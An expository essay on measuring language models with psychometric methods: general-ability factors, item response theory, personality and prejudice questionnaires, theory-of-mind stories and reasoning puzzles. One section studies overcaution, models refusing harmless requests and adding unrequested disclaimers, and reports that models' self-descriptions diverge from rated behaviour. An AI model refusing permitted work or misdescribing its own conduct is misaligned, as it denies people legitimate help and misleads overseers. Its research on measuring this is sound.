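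The share depends on which tests and models researchers include. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for the main component, but from only 19 models and five question sets. MMLU-Pro, which was not one of those five, had almost no correlation (0.04) with the programming set HumanEval. Ilić and Gignac suspect that their 66% was inflated because their tests were similar. They declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence", partly because they expect such intelligence to be evident in spatial as well as verbal tests.

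### General ability, size or shared data

Scores in different subjects would rise together if a general ability helped with every kind of question, but they can also rise together because some models are larger and had more training. Suppose half the models are small and average 40% in both law and chemistry, while the other half are large and average 80% in both. Within each half, scores in each subject have a standard deviation of ten points, and law and chemistry scores are uncorrelated. Across all the models, the correlation between law and chemistry scores is 0.8, because the variance between the halves is 400 and the variance within them is 100.

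Shared training data could have a similar effect. Models trained on the same collections of text would do well on the same subjects, and practice with multiple-choice questions would raise scores on every question set in that format.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, tried to separate model size from ability. Across 4,395 models, scores on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters could predict, the average correlation fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation but not all of it. The rest could reflect a general ability, or differences in training that the number of parameters doesn't capture, such as the amount and quality of the data.

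Standard factor analysis found one dominant factor that was related to model size and accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities influence scores along an S-shaped curve. Its three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an artifact of model size.

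The results don't support this conclusion well. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve, not the inclusion of size, seems to have split the dominant factor. Including size improved two measures that balance fit against complexity, but it made the usual measures of fit slightly worse.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The advantage over the earlier method was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. There is better support for the finding that a model's answers to other tasks predict its score much better than its size does.

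Even a perfect correlation between the general factor and model size would not rule out a general ability. Age predicts children's scores on almost every school test, but older children do know more. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to change one cause at a time, for example by training models of the same size on different data and checking which scores rise.

### One dimension and independent answers

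Most of these methods describe each language model with a single ability. In the two-parameter model, a language model with a higher ability has a higher chance of solving every question. The Phi-3 and DeepSeek models don't fit this pattern well. DeepSeek's model solved 61% of the questions about counting objects and the Phi-3 model solved 39%, but on questions about the order of adjectives, the Phi-3 model solved 92% and DeepSeek's solved 56%.

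Luo and colleagues allow for such differences by placing models and questions on a two-dimensional map. The closer a model is to a question, the higher its chance of solving it, after accounting for the model's overall performance and the question's difficulty. Questions from the same task often clustered by their correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". Part of this pattern may come from how answers are scored. In a separate test of 18 models, the clustering was stronger when the scoring program compared the probabilities of the option letters than when it compared those of the full answers.

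When Luo and colleagues removed the part of each score that their method attributed to particular correct answers, the Phi-3 model fell from 396th to 814th of 1,348, and DeepSeek's rose from 344th to 97th. The new ranking may not be better, since a similar adjustment in the separate test made the ranking agree less with one based on the full text of the answers. But the map improved predictions of answers left out of the analysis, even after allowing for how well each model did with each correct answer in each task. This is good evidence that models differ in ways that a single ability doesn't capture.

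One dimension may still be enough for some purposes. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they estimated several abilities at once than when they estimated one ability per question set. Researchers can use a single number to track a model's progress during training, but someone choosing a model to count objects should look at results on the counting questions.

The estimates also assume that once a model's ability is known, its answer to one question doesn't help predict its answer to another. Variants of the ducks problem violate this assumption, so including them makes the ability estimate look more precise than it is, as it does with an ordinary score.

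### Which models, and in which language

Researchers who study people can sample from a defined population, such as the adults of a country. Kearns doubts that language models form a population in this sense. Companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and the available models change quickly. In the law and chemistry example, a study of only the large models would find no general factor. Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models, which cut their sample from 3,862 to 591. Land and Bikel left out models whose answers were nearly identical to another's, but warn that the remaining 114 still provide less information than 114 independent models would.

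Comparing groups requires measurement invariance, meaning that the questions work the same way for each group. Researchers can test for this by giving the same models the same questions in several languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models translated versions of GSM8K problems in 11 languages and MMLU questions in seven. Rankings of the arithmetic problems by difficulty were moderately similar across languages (0.54, where 1 means identical rankings), but rankings by how well the problems discriminated between models were barely similar (0.19).

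They then looked for questions that became unusually hard or easy in translation, after allowing for some languages being harder overall. Compared with English, 48.3% of the arithmetic problems they tested and 31.8% of the MMLU questions had shifted in difficulty. Swahili had the highest share on MMLU, at 69%. So a lower score in Swahili may partly reflect changes in the questions, not just a model's weaker command of the subject. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may show smaller shifts.

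Estimated abilities can also depend on the testing procedure. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two public collections, one that recorded the probabilities models gave to the correct options and one that recorded only whether answers were right or wrong. The estimates shifted systematically between the two. Takayama and Shimizu use "ability" to mean performance on a particular question set under a particular procedure, not general intelligence or reasoning.

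### Fit and meaning

A statistical model that fits the answers closely may not be the most useful one. Dhar and colleagues found that adding a parameter for discrimination, and then one for guessing, improved the fit within most sets of questions in a single language. They then used each version to pick informative MMLU questions in one language and checked how well these reproduced the ranking of language models in another. The rank correlation was 0.88 with difficulty alone, 0.78 with discrimination added and 0.73 with guessing added as well. The more detailed versions had apparently captured features of the questions that did not carry over in translation. Choosing questions by the language models' average accuracy worked as well as using difficulty alone.

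A good fit does not determine what a factor means. Suppose two unrelated factors, which a researcher calls knowledge and reasoning, explain the correlations between ten question sets. Their sum and difference, suitably rescaled, explain the same correlations exactly as well. The researcher could instead report a general ability and a tendency to be better at knowledge than at reasoning. Collecting more data on these ten sets would not help the researcher choose between the two descriptions.

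Kearns interpreted the three main factors by looking at which tasks had high loadings on each. The third was strongest in tasks that require keeping track of changing situations, so it may reflect that ability. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but all the tasks were multiple choice, so skill with the format could contribute to every factor. A researcher could test the hypothesis by writing new questions about changing situations in a different format. If it is right, scores on these questions should follow the third factor much more closely than scores on equally difficult questions that don't require keeping track of anything.

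## Psychological tests designed for people

Researchers can borrow a questionnaire whose factors psychologists have already studied, instead of interpreting new factors themselves. Many have given language models personality tests, and some have used scales for sexism, racism and moral values. But psychologists worked out what these scores mean by studying people, and the same score may mean something else for a model.

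### How psychologists calibrate a questionnaire

The best-known personality tests measure the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. In one of them, the BFI-2, people rate 60 statements about themselves from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). One statement is "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things."

Sühr and colleagues describe how psychologists build such a test. The psychologists write statements for a particular population, in this case English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and collect answers from a sample. They use factor analysis to find which answers rise and fall together. They then replace statements whose answers don't track the intended trait and check the rest on answers they had set aside. They use the scores to describe individuals and predict behaviour only after these steps.

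For a single trait, calibration means estimating the numbers in this equation:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Xᵢ is the answer to statement i, and ξ is the person's level of the trait, with 0 as the average. αᵢ is the typical answer at that average level. The loading, λᵢ, is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit, and εᵢ covers everything else that affects the answer.

Suppose that for people α is 3 and λ is 0.5, so a person two units above average in extraversion typically answers 4. If training has made models inclined to agree, so that they have the same λ but an α of 4, a model of average extraversion also typically answers 4. The same answer would then indicate a higher level of extraversion in a person than in a model.

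Measurement invariance rules this out. It requires that

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where F is the distribution of answers and g is the group, here people or models. In other words, once we know the level of the trait, knowing the group tells us nothing more about the answers. If only α differs between the groups, researchers can still compare differences within each group, but not the groups' averages. If λ differs too, a one-point difference between two models means something else than a one-point difference between two people.

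Sühr and colleagues estimated how strongly the statement about being inventive loads on open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the loading was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variance in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, which corresponds to about 6%. The human figure reflects lasting differences between people, while runs of one model differ mainly by chance, so the low loading doesn't show whether open-mindedness could distinguish one model from another. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a single model as a population is disputable.

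### Average scores that look human

Personality tests include pairs of opposite statements to detect people who agree with everything. Suppose a model answers 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 to both "I am outgoing" and "I am reserved". The second statement is reverse-scored, so the researcher subtracts the answer from 6 and gets 2. The model's extraversion score is the average of 4 and 2, which is 3, the middle of the scale. A program that gave the same answer to every statement would also score 3, as long as half the statements were reversed.

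Human averages on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one sample, so a model that scores 3 looks like a typical person. Sühr and colleagues consider this similarity very weak evidence that the model has a personality. A researcher could also explain a score far from the human average as an unusual personality, so hardly any result would count against the claim.

The answers to opposite statements reveal more than the average. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) used another Big Five test that about a million people had taken online. They subtracted the average for reverse-scored statements from the average for the others. This difference, which they call agree bias, is 2 in the example above and close to zero for the average person. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's bias exceeded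 that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

Newer models may be less inclined to agree. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found gaps of at most 0.22 points between ordinary and reversed statements, though with a different questionnaire.

### Whether models' answers form the same factors

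Factor analysis requires answers that vary, but a model often gives the same answer to a statement each time. In the 2023 study, the three models therefore completed the BFI-2 while imitating 100 fictional people, each described in a few short sentences such as "I love to hike." In human data, the statements fall into five groups, one for each trait, and reversed statements have loadings of the opposite sign. None of the models reproduced the five groups. GPT-4 came closest, partly separating ordinary statements from reversed ones.

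The table shows results from sessions in which a model could see its earlier answers. Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly answers about the same trait rise and fall together, and 0.7 is usually acceptable. The other columns show how well the answers fit two versions of the human factor model, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is the usual minimum.

| | Cronbach's alpha | Fit, one factor per trait | Fit, three facets per trait |
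|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Llama 2's answers have the highest alpha but the worst fit with one factor per trait, so consistent answers alone do not show that a test measures the intended trait. The one-factor column is weak evidence that people and models differ, because the human answers also fit poorly and GPT-4's answers fit about as well as the human ones. The difference is much clearer when each trait has three facets, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion.

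Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg also applied factor analysis to models' answers in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024). The factors they found were arbitrary and didn't match the human ones, as Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports better results. The researchers gave 18 models two personality questionnaires and 11 related tests, and also asked the models to imitate fictional people while answering. According to Jung and colleagues, reliability and validity were high for eight of the models. The larger models trained to follow instructions did best. Prompting models to show more or less of a trait also shifted their later writing in the expected direction.

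Sühr and colleagues (2023) suggest two reasons for the conflicting results. One of Serapio-García's questionnaires has 300 items, and longer tests tend to be more reliable. The PaLM models Serapio-García tested may also have been better at imitating a range of people. Jung and colleagues add that the results may depend on which fictional people the researchers choose.

All these analyses mainly measure how well a model plays characters. An actor could answer a questionnaire consistently as a shy man and then as a confident one, but neither set of answers would describe the actor.

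### Sexism, racism and morality

Jung and colleagues treated each of 17 models as one subject instead of using fictional people. They used established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, and first checked whether small changes affected the answers. Rewording the statements changed most models' answers no more than it changed those of 144 people. Changing a colon to a question mark usually had little effect, but reversing the answer options had a much larger one. Only 28% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on the racism scale stayed the same, and only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's on the sexism scale.

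Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Models with higher racism scores tended to have higher sexism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47). Respect for authority correlated with a protective, condescending form of sexism (0.43), and concern for fairness correlated with less hostility towards women (−0.37). These results are tentative because, with 17 models, a correlation must reach about 0.49 to be significant in a two-sided test.

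The researchers then compared the scores with behaviour in three tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. If the questionnaires worked as intended, models with higher sexism scores would write more stereotyped letters, for example. The correlations between scores and behaviour were weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models with lower scores tended to behave worse.

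One likely reason is that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's training against prejudice, while a request for a reference letter does not. The tasks also have weaknesses. The list of stereotypically female words for the letters includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so ordinary pronoun use raises the count for women. In the housing task, the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, showed almost no bias, perhaps because it had learned too little about the neighbourhoods to favour anyone. Better tasks might therefore give different correlations. Until someone finds a positive correlation, a low sexism score is not evidence that a model writes fair letters.

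### A review of 25 studies

Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024), in *Is Machine Psychology here?*, drew seven requirements from professional standards for testing people and applied them to 25 studies of models, published between June 2022 and September 2023.

| Requirement | Question for the researcher | Result in the 25 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Do repeated or reworded tests give the same result? | 12 investigated this |
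| Validity | Does the test measure the intended construct in models? | 7 investigated this |
| Suitability | Can the model handle the format? | All used a suitable format |
| Undisclosed material | Could the model have seen the test in training? | 9 changed the items or wrote new ones |
| Validity for every model | Does the test work for each model in a comparison? | 1 of 10 relevant studies analysed this thoroughly |
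| Valid translation | Does the test still work in another language? | 1 of 2 relevant studies used validated translations |
| Transparency | Could others repeat the test exactly? | 2 fully met this |

No study met all seven requirements, even though Löhn and colleagues accepted any evidence in favour, however limited. The figure for transparency is low because many studies used commercial models, which providers can withdraw.

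Some of the requirements are hard to meet together. Hagendorff and colleagues advise researchers to change the wording, characters and order of published tests so that models can't rely on memory. Löhn and colleagues point out that a changed test needs new evidence of validity. Only one of the nine studies that changed their items supplied any, by showing that a model's answers to the original and reworded items were similar.

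### The dispute over human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue in a position paper that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specific to AI. They compare a model's personality score to the reading of a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would take a reading of zero to mean the robot had died. They favour a definition under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They also apply the argument to exams, because a high bar exam score may lead people to trust a model as they would a lawyer. They don't object to using question sets to rank models on a task.

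Hagendorff and colleagues defend "machine psychology", mainly in the form of experiments. They doubt self-reports in both people and models, and advise treating a questionnaire result as a property of a model with a particular prompt. In an experiment, researchers predict how a system would behave with and without a certain ability or bias, then add control conditions to rule out other explanations. For example, researchers have had models play repeated games to study whether they cooperate. Such an experiment can be informative even if models have no personality in the human sense.

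Both groups of researchers therefore agree that a questionnaire score alone doesn't reveal a model's personality, but they disagree about when to use psychological terms for models. Hagendorff and colleagues think that words such as "intuition" can help explain a model's behaviour even when nobody knows the mechanism, just as they do with people. Sühr and colleagues first want evidence that a trait relates to other measures in models as it does in people, because readers who see a familiar word will expect models to resemble people. This requirement seems reasonable for words like "personality" and "intelligence", but it matters less for a plain description of behaviour, such as "agrees with users who are wrong".

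Serapio-García's results mostly support a different claim, that prompts can give a chatbot a consistent manner. This could help a developer even if the underlying model has no personality of its own. The results conflict with the other factor analyses only on whether models that imitate many people vary as real people do.

### Building a test for models

A test made for models may still measure the same human traits as tests made for people, and may not measure them any better. TRAIT, for instance, has 8,000 questions about situations, but *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among instruments that measure the Big Five and other human traits.

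Contreras built a questionnaire from behaviours on which models are known to differ, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models rated 240 statements about their own behaviour and answered 60 questions about scenarios, 30 times each. Factor analysis of the ratings produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The same factors appeared in a separate half of the runs, and each had an alpha of at least 0.93.

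The models also replied to 20 ordinary prompts, five times each. People rated 300 of the replies, and three language models rated all 2,500. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings averaged 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For guardedness, on which the human ratings were most reliable, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with so few models even that could be due to chance.

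This questionnaire avoided human vocabulary, so that vocabulary can't be the only problem. Models' self-descriptions may be a poor guide to what they do. The format may also matter, because the scenario questions and the ratings ranked the models in unrelated orders. Checking the questionnaire only against AI judges would have been misleading, because self-descriptions of responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's.

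A test of behaviour would avoid relying on self-description. To measure overcaution, for example, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Define the behaviour and check that models differ in it. Overcaution could mean refusing harmless requests. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose other candidates, such as how easily a user can talk a model out of a correct answer.
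2. Decide whether the subject is a model by itself or a product with its standing instructions.
3. Write harmless requests that sound dangerous, along with some that really are dangerous. A model that refuses both kinds differs from one that misjudges only the harmless ones.
4. Try the requests on many models, discard those that don't work, and check the rest on models that played no part in the selection. Test measurement invariance between model families and languages.
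5. Train a copy of a model to be more cautious and see whether its score rises. Psychologists can rarely change a trait directly, but here researchers can test whether the attribute causes the score.
6. Compare the scores with human ratings of replies to new, ordinary requests.

The fourth step assumes that models form a population to sample from. Kearns doubts this, and Sühr and colleagues consider it an open problem. A test that works for this year's models may therefore need recalibrating for next year's.

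## What right and wrong answers reveal about reasoning

Questions with right answers avoid the problems of self-description, but their scores can mislead too. In one story from a test of social understanding, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will get new ones. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no.

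In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave people and models stories in which a speaker unknowingly says something offensive, then asked whether the speaker knew the fact that made it offensive. Meta's LLaMA2-70B scored higher than the people. GPT-4 scored lower, although it matched or beat people on every other test in the study. But the correct answer was "no" for every story, so a model could get full marks by always answering "no". The researchers then wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know. LLaMA2 answered these much as it answered neutral versions, which suggests that its high score came from a bias toward answering that the speaker didn't know. Nearly all of GPT-4's wrong answers said that the story didn't give enough information. When the researchers asked instead whether the speaker more likely knew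 or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time.

LLaMA2 had apparently succeeded through a shortcut, and GPT-4 had failed through caution. The original scores revealed neither.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's competence, which is what it is able to do, from its performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to machines. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support.

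Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or using different materials suited to each. The evidence comes from image recognition, where one program labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle". The label seems less bizarre given that the program had to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such a list agreed with the program more often than expected by chance.

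In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models in only one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a model succeeded without competence, but seldom that it failed despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf consider this a human-centred bias, as is dismissing a model's method because people would use a different one. For example, a program with a general method for addition can add even if no person adds that way, whereas a program that only looks up memorised sums can't.

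Three kinds of obstacle can make a model answer wrongly even when it has the ability being tested. The first is an extra demand in the task. A model may give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", yet answer wrongly when asked which sentence is better. The second is too little computation, as when a model must answer without writing out any steps. The third is interference. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic had learned a general method, but memorised answers still spoiled some of their results.

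This argument could excuse any failure, since there is always some obstacle to blame. To be convincing, it has to predict that accuracy will recover when researchers remove the obstacle, and that the model will also struggle with other tasks that contain it. A shortcut explanation should likewise predict which questions the model will get wrong and what wrong answers it will give.

### The bag of popcorn

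Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. Kosinski (2023) tested it in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* with stories about false beliefs. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. The model has to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". In the first version of the study, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%.

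In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) altered a story about Sam and a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". When the bag was transparent and Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" as what she believed was inside. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read, when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

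The result for the transparent bag depended on the question. When the prompt was "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", GPT-3.5 ranked "popcorn" first, by 58% to 36%. Ullman first reported a mistake here too, but later traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt. The correction weakens the case that GPT-3.5 failed to account for the bag being transparent, but it also shows that the model is hardly robust, since an extra space changed its answer.

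Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine solves 100 small multiplications but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small ones. That inference is reasonable for a calculator, but a person who knows how to multiply might also fail at 213 × 261 without pen and paper, so the failure alone doesn't show whether the machine can multiply.

Kosinski responded to criticism by revising the stories and adding controls in which the character's belief is true, for example because she looks inside the bag. Each of the 40 tasks now had eight stories with two questions each, and to solve a task, a model had to answer all 16 correctly. The older model GPT-3-davinci-003 went from solving 90% of tasks to 60% with the revised stories, and to 20% with the controls. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%.

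Kosinski compares GPT-4's 75% to the performance of six-year-olds, but the children's studies used more lenient scoring. Solving a task required 16 correct answers, so if a model's errors were independent, it would need to answer about 98% of the questions correctly to solve 75% of the tasks (0.982¹⁶ ≈ 0.75). The age comparison is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4 and a child differ. The controls are more informative, because a model that always repeats the label would fail every task.

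### Whether the altered stories are the same problem

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested Ullman's alterations on more stories. In one group of stories, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-4 was right about the absent person's belief 97.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 0% when the objects were in plain view on the containers rather than in them, and also when the containers were transparent.

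Lin cites the fall in GPT-4's accuracy from 97.5% to 0% as a sign that it relied on superficial cues. The figures match the original paper, but the sets of altered stories are small. Of the 73 stories, 20 seem to have been originals, which leaves about 13 for each of the four alterations. If GPT-4 failed all 13 stories in a set, the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would still run up to 25%, which is low enough to show a real weakness.

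An older model, davinci-002, answered 71% of the "on" questions correctly, but it may not have understood beliefs better. In all the altered stories, the person knows where the object is, so a model that always gives the true location gets them right and gets the originals wrong. Only success on both kinds of story is evidence that a model isn't always giving the true location.

The alterations also change more than the belief. In Ullman's "on" version, John looks around the room, where the cat is in plain view, and the model has to predict where he "will look for" it. People don't usually look for something they can see, so the wording suggests that John hasn't noticed the cat. Strachan and colleagues gave Ullman's alterations to 757 people, who also failed on half of them. This undermines the assumption that the changes are trivial for anyone with a theory of mind. It also undermines Shapira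 and colleagues' rule that a model that fails even one such task lacks the ability in general, because most people would probably fail by that standard.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out the same double standard in tests of grammar, where researchers may excuse people's mistakes as slips but treat a model's as evidence of ignorance.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which models go wrong. They took 14 stories about mislabelled transparent containers, added one piece of information at a time, and collected 20 answers to each version. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

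| Version of the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| It is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognizes what is inside | 90% |
| She looks and recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualizes what is inside | 56% |

Kosinski had suggested that models might fail on transparent containers because they don't understand transparency. That now looks unlikely for GPT-4, since explaining transparency made no difference. Saying that the character recognized the contents produced the large gain. The last two rows rule out most simpler explanations for that gain, such as the longer text or the mention of a mental state.

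This obstacle may not have been only incidental, because knowing that people recognize what they look at is arguably part of theory of mind, and the added words come close to giving away the answer. Pi and colleagues conclude that models do more than match patterns but lack a robust, human-like theory of mind, which is a fair description of GPT-4 in 2023.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) used new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because models could have learned the published ones. Newer models trained to reason before answering, such as GPT-5, were consistently more robust to the changes. The paper attributes this to finding the right solution more reliably, not to a new form of reasoning about minds.

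*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions to give another agent a particular belief without talking the agent into it. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants did, though its success depended more on context than theirs. Completing these tasks is stronger evidence of reasoning about beliefs than naming a character's belief, because the model has to use beliefs to choose what to do.

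A model that answers questions about stories correctly may still lack a coherent understanding of minds. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o's judgements resembled people's on a simple task but not on a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do also fitted poorly with its inferences about their mental states. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so researchers would have to repeat the test on current models before drawing conclusions about them.

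### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat average human performance on new analogy problems. In one problem, ABC changes to ABE, and the model has to change MNO the same way. The third letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ.

The ordinary alphabet appears countless times in models' training data, so Lewis and Mitchell tested models on analogies that used a shuffled one, as Millière and Rathkopf recount. For example, if the shuffled alphabet begins D K B T M R A H and DKB changes to DKM, then TMR should change to TMH, because the last letter moves forward two places. The models' accuracy fell with the shuffled alphabet, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

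Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. GPT-4 could solve such problems when a program did the counting. People also have to keep track of steps, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet, so this may be easier for them.

Lewis and Mitchell checked that models could name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet. That is easier than solving an analogy that requires moving two places while keeping track of the rest of the problem. A closer control would give the model the same alphabet and ask which letter comes two places after R. If the model can't answer, its failure on the analogy is weak evidence that it can't reason by analogy. Trouble with counting is a poor explanation for the failure if the model answers the control question correctly.

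The reply shows that Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion is too strong, but their test is still useful. Someone who needs a model to apply a rule to unfamiliar material without tools would want to know about the failure, whatever its cause.

### New numbers and small kiwis

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple applied the same idea to arithmetic in 2024 with GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to make 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems. Someone who understands the problem about Janet's ducks should also solve it with 19 eggs instead of 16. Many models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Gemma 2 9B scored 87% on the originals and averaged 79% on the variants, while GPT-4o scored about 95% on both.

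The researchers saw the drops in accuracy, and the variation between sets of 100 variants, as signs that models match patterns instead of reasoning. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that much of this was consistent with chance. A model with 79% accuracy on 100 independent questions would typically vary by about four points from one set to the next. Gemma's scores varied by about three, so chance alone could explain that variation. Most models' drops were also too small to be statistically significant individually. A drop shared by many models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered variants of the same 100 original questions.

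Some falls in accuracy, including Gemma's, are larger than chance would easily produce. But the new numbers in the questions were often larger than the old ones, which makes the arithmetic harder. A fall could therefore come from weak calculation as well as from memorised answers. Researchers could separate the two causes by choosing new numbers similar in size to the old ones and by testing the model on the arithmetic alone.

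A second experiment added an irrelevant clause to math word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to about 65 points, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost about 17.

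These falls are far too large for the statistical objection to account for, and the wrong answer of 185 shows that the models misused the clause by subtracting the small kiwis. Their reason for doing so is less certain. Nearly every number matters in school problems, so a pupil might also assume that the small kiwis don't count. The study had no human comparison group to show how often people make this mistake. Worked examples did little to help most of the models, which suggests that they hadn't merely misunderstood the task. The experiment is good evidence that models of 2024 were easily distracted, but not that they did no reasoning.

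### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and other researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made any size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The rules stay the same as disks are added, but the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

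On small puzzles, models did about as well without extended reasoning as with it. Extended reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones accuracy collapsed to zero. As puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the collapse.

Alex Lawsen replied that the models had to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi, and that long lists exceeded their output limits. If a move takes ten tokens, 15 disks need about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 limit. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed by ten disks, which need only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models could write one. However, writing a short program that appears in many textbooks doesn't show that a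 model can carry out the method itself.

A model's score on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse as disks are added even if its accuracy on each move stays the same. A model with a 99% chance of making each move correctly would complete seven disks (127 moves) 28% of the time and ten disks (1,023 moves) almost never. At 99.9%, it would complete ten disks 36% of the time. The puzzle therefore measures accuracy over long sequences as much as the ability to find a method.

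Another objection, that the study counted models' failures on unsolvable puzzles as errors, was correct. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be together. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later repeated the experiments. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the tests used only solvable puzzles. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they could solve it in stages. The models' difficulty in carrying out a long procedure was therefore real, and the observation that they sometimes reasoned less as puzzles got harder also held up, but neither finding showed that their thinking was an illusion.

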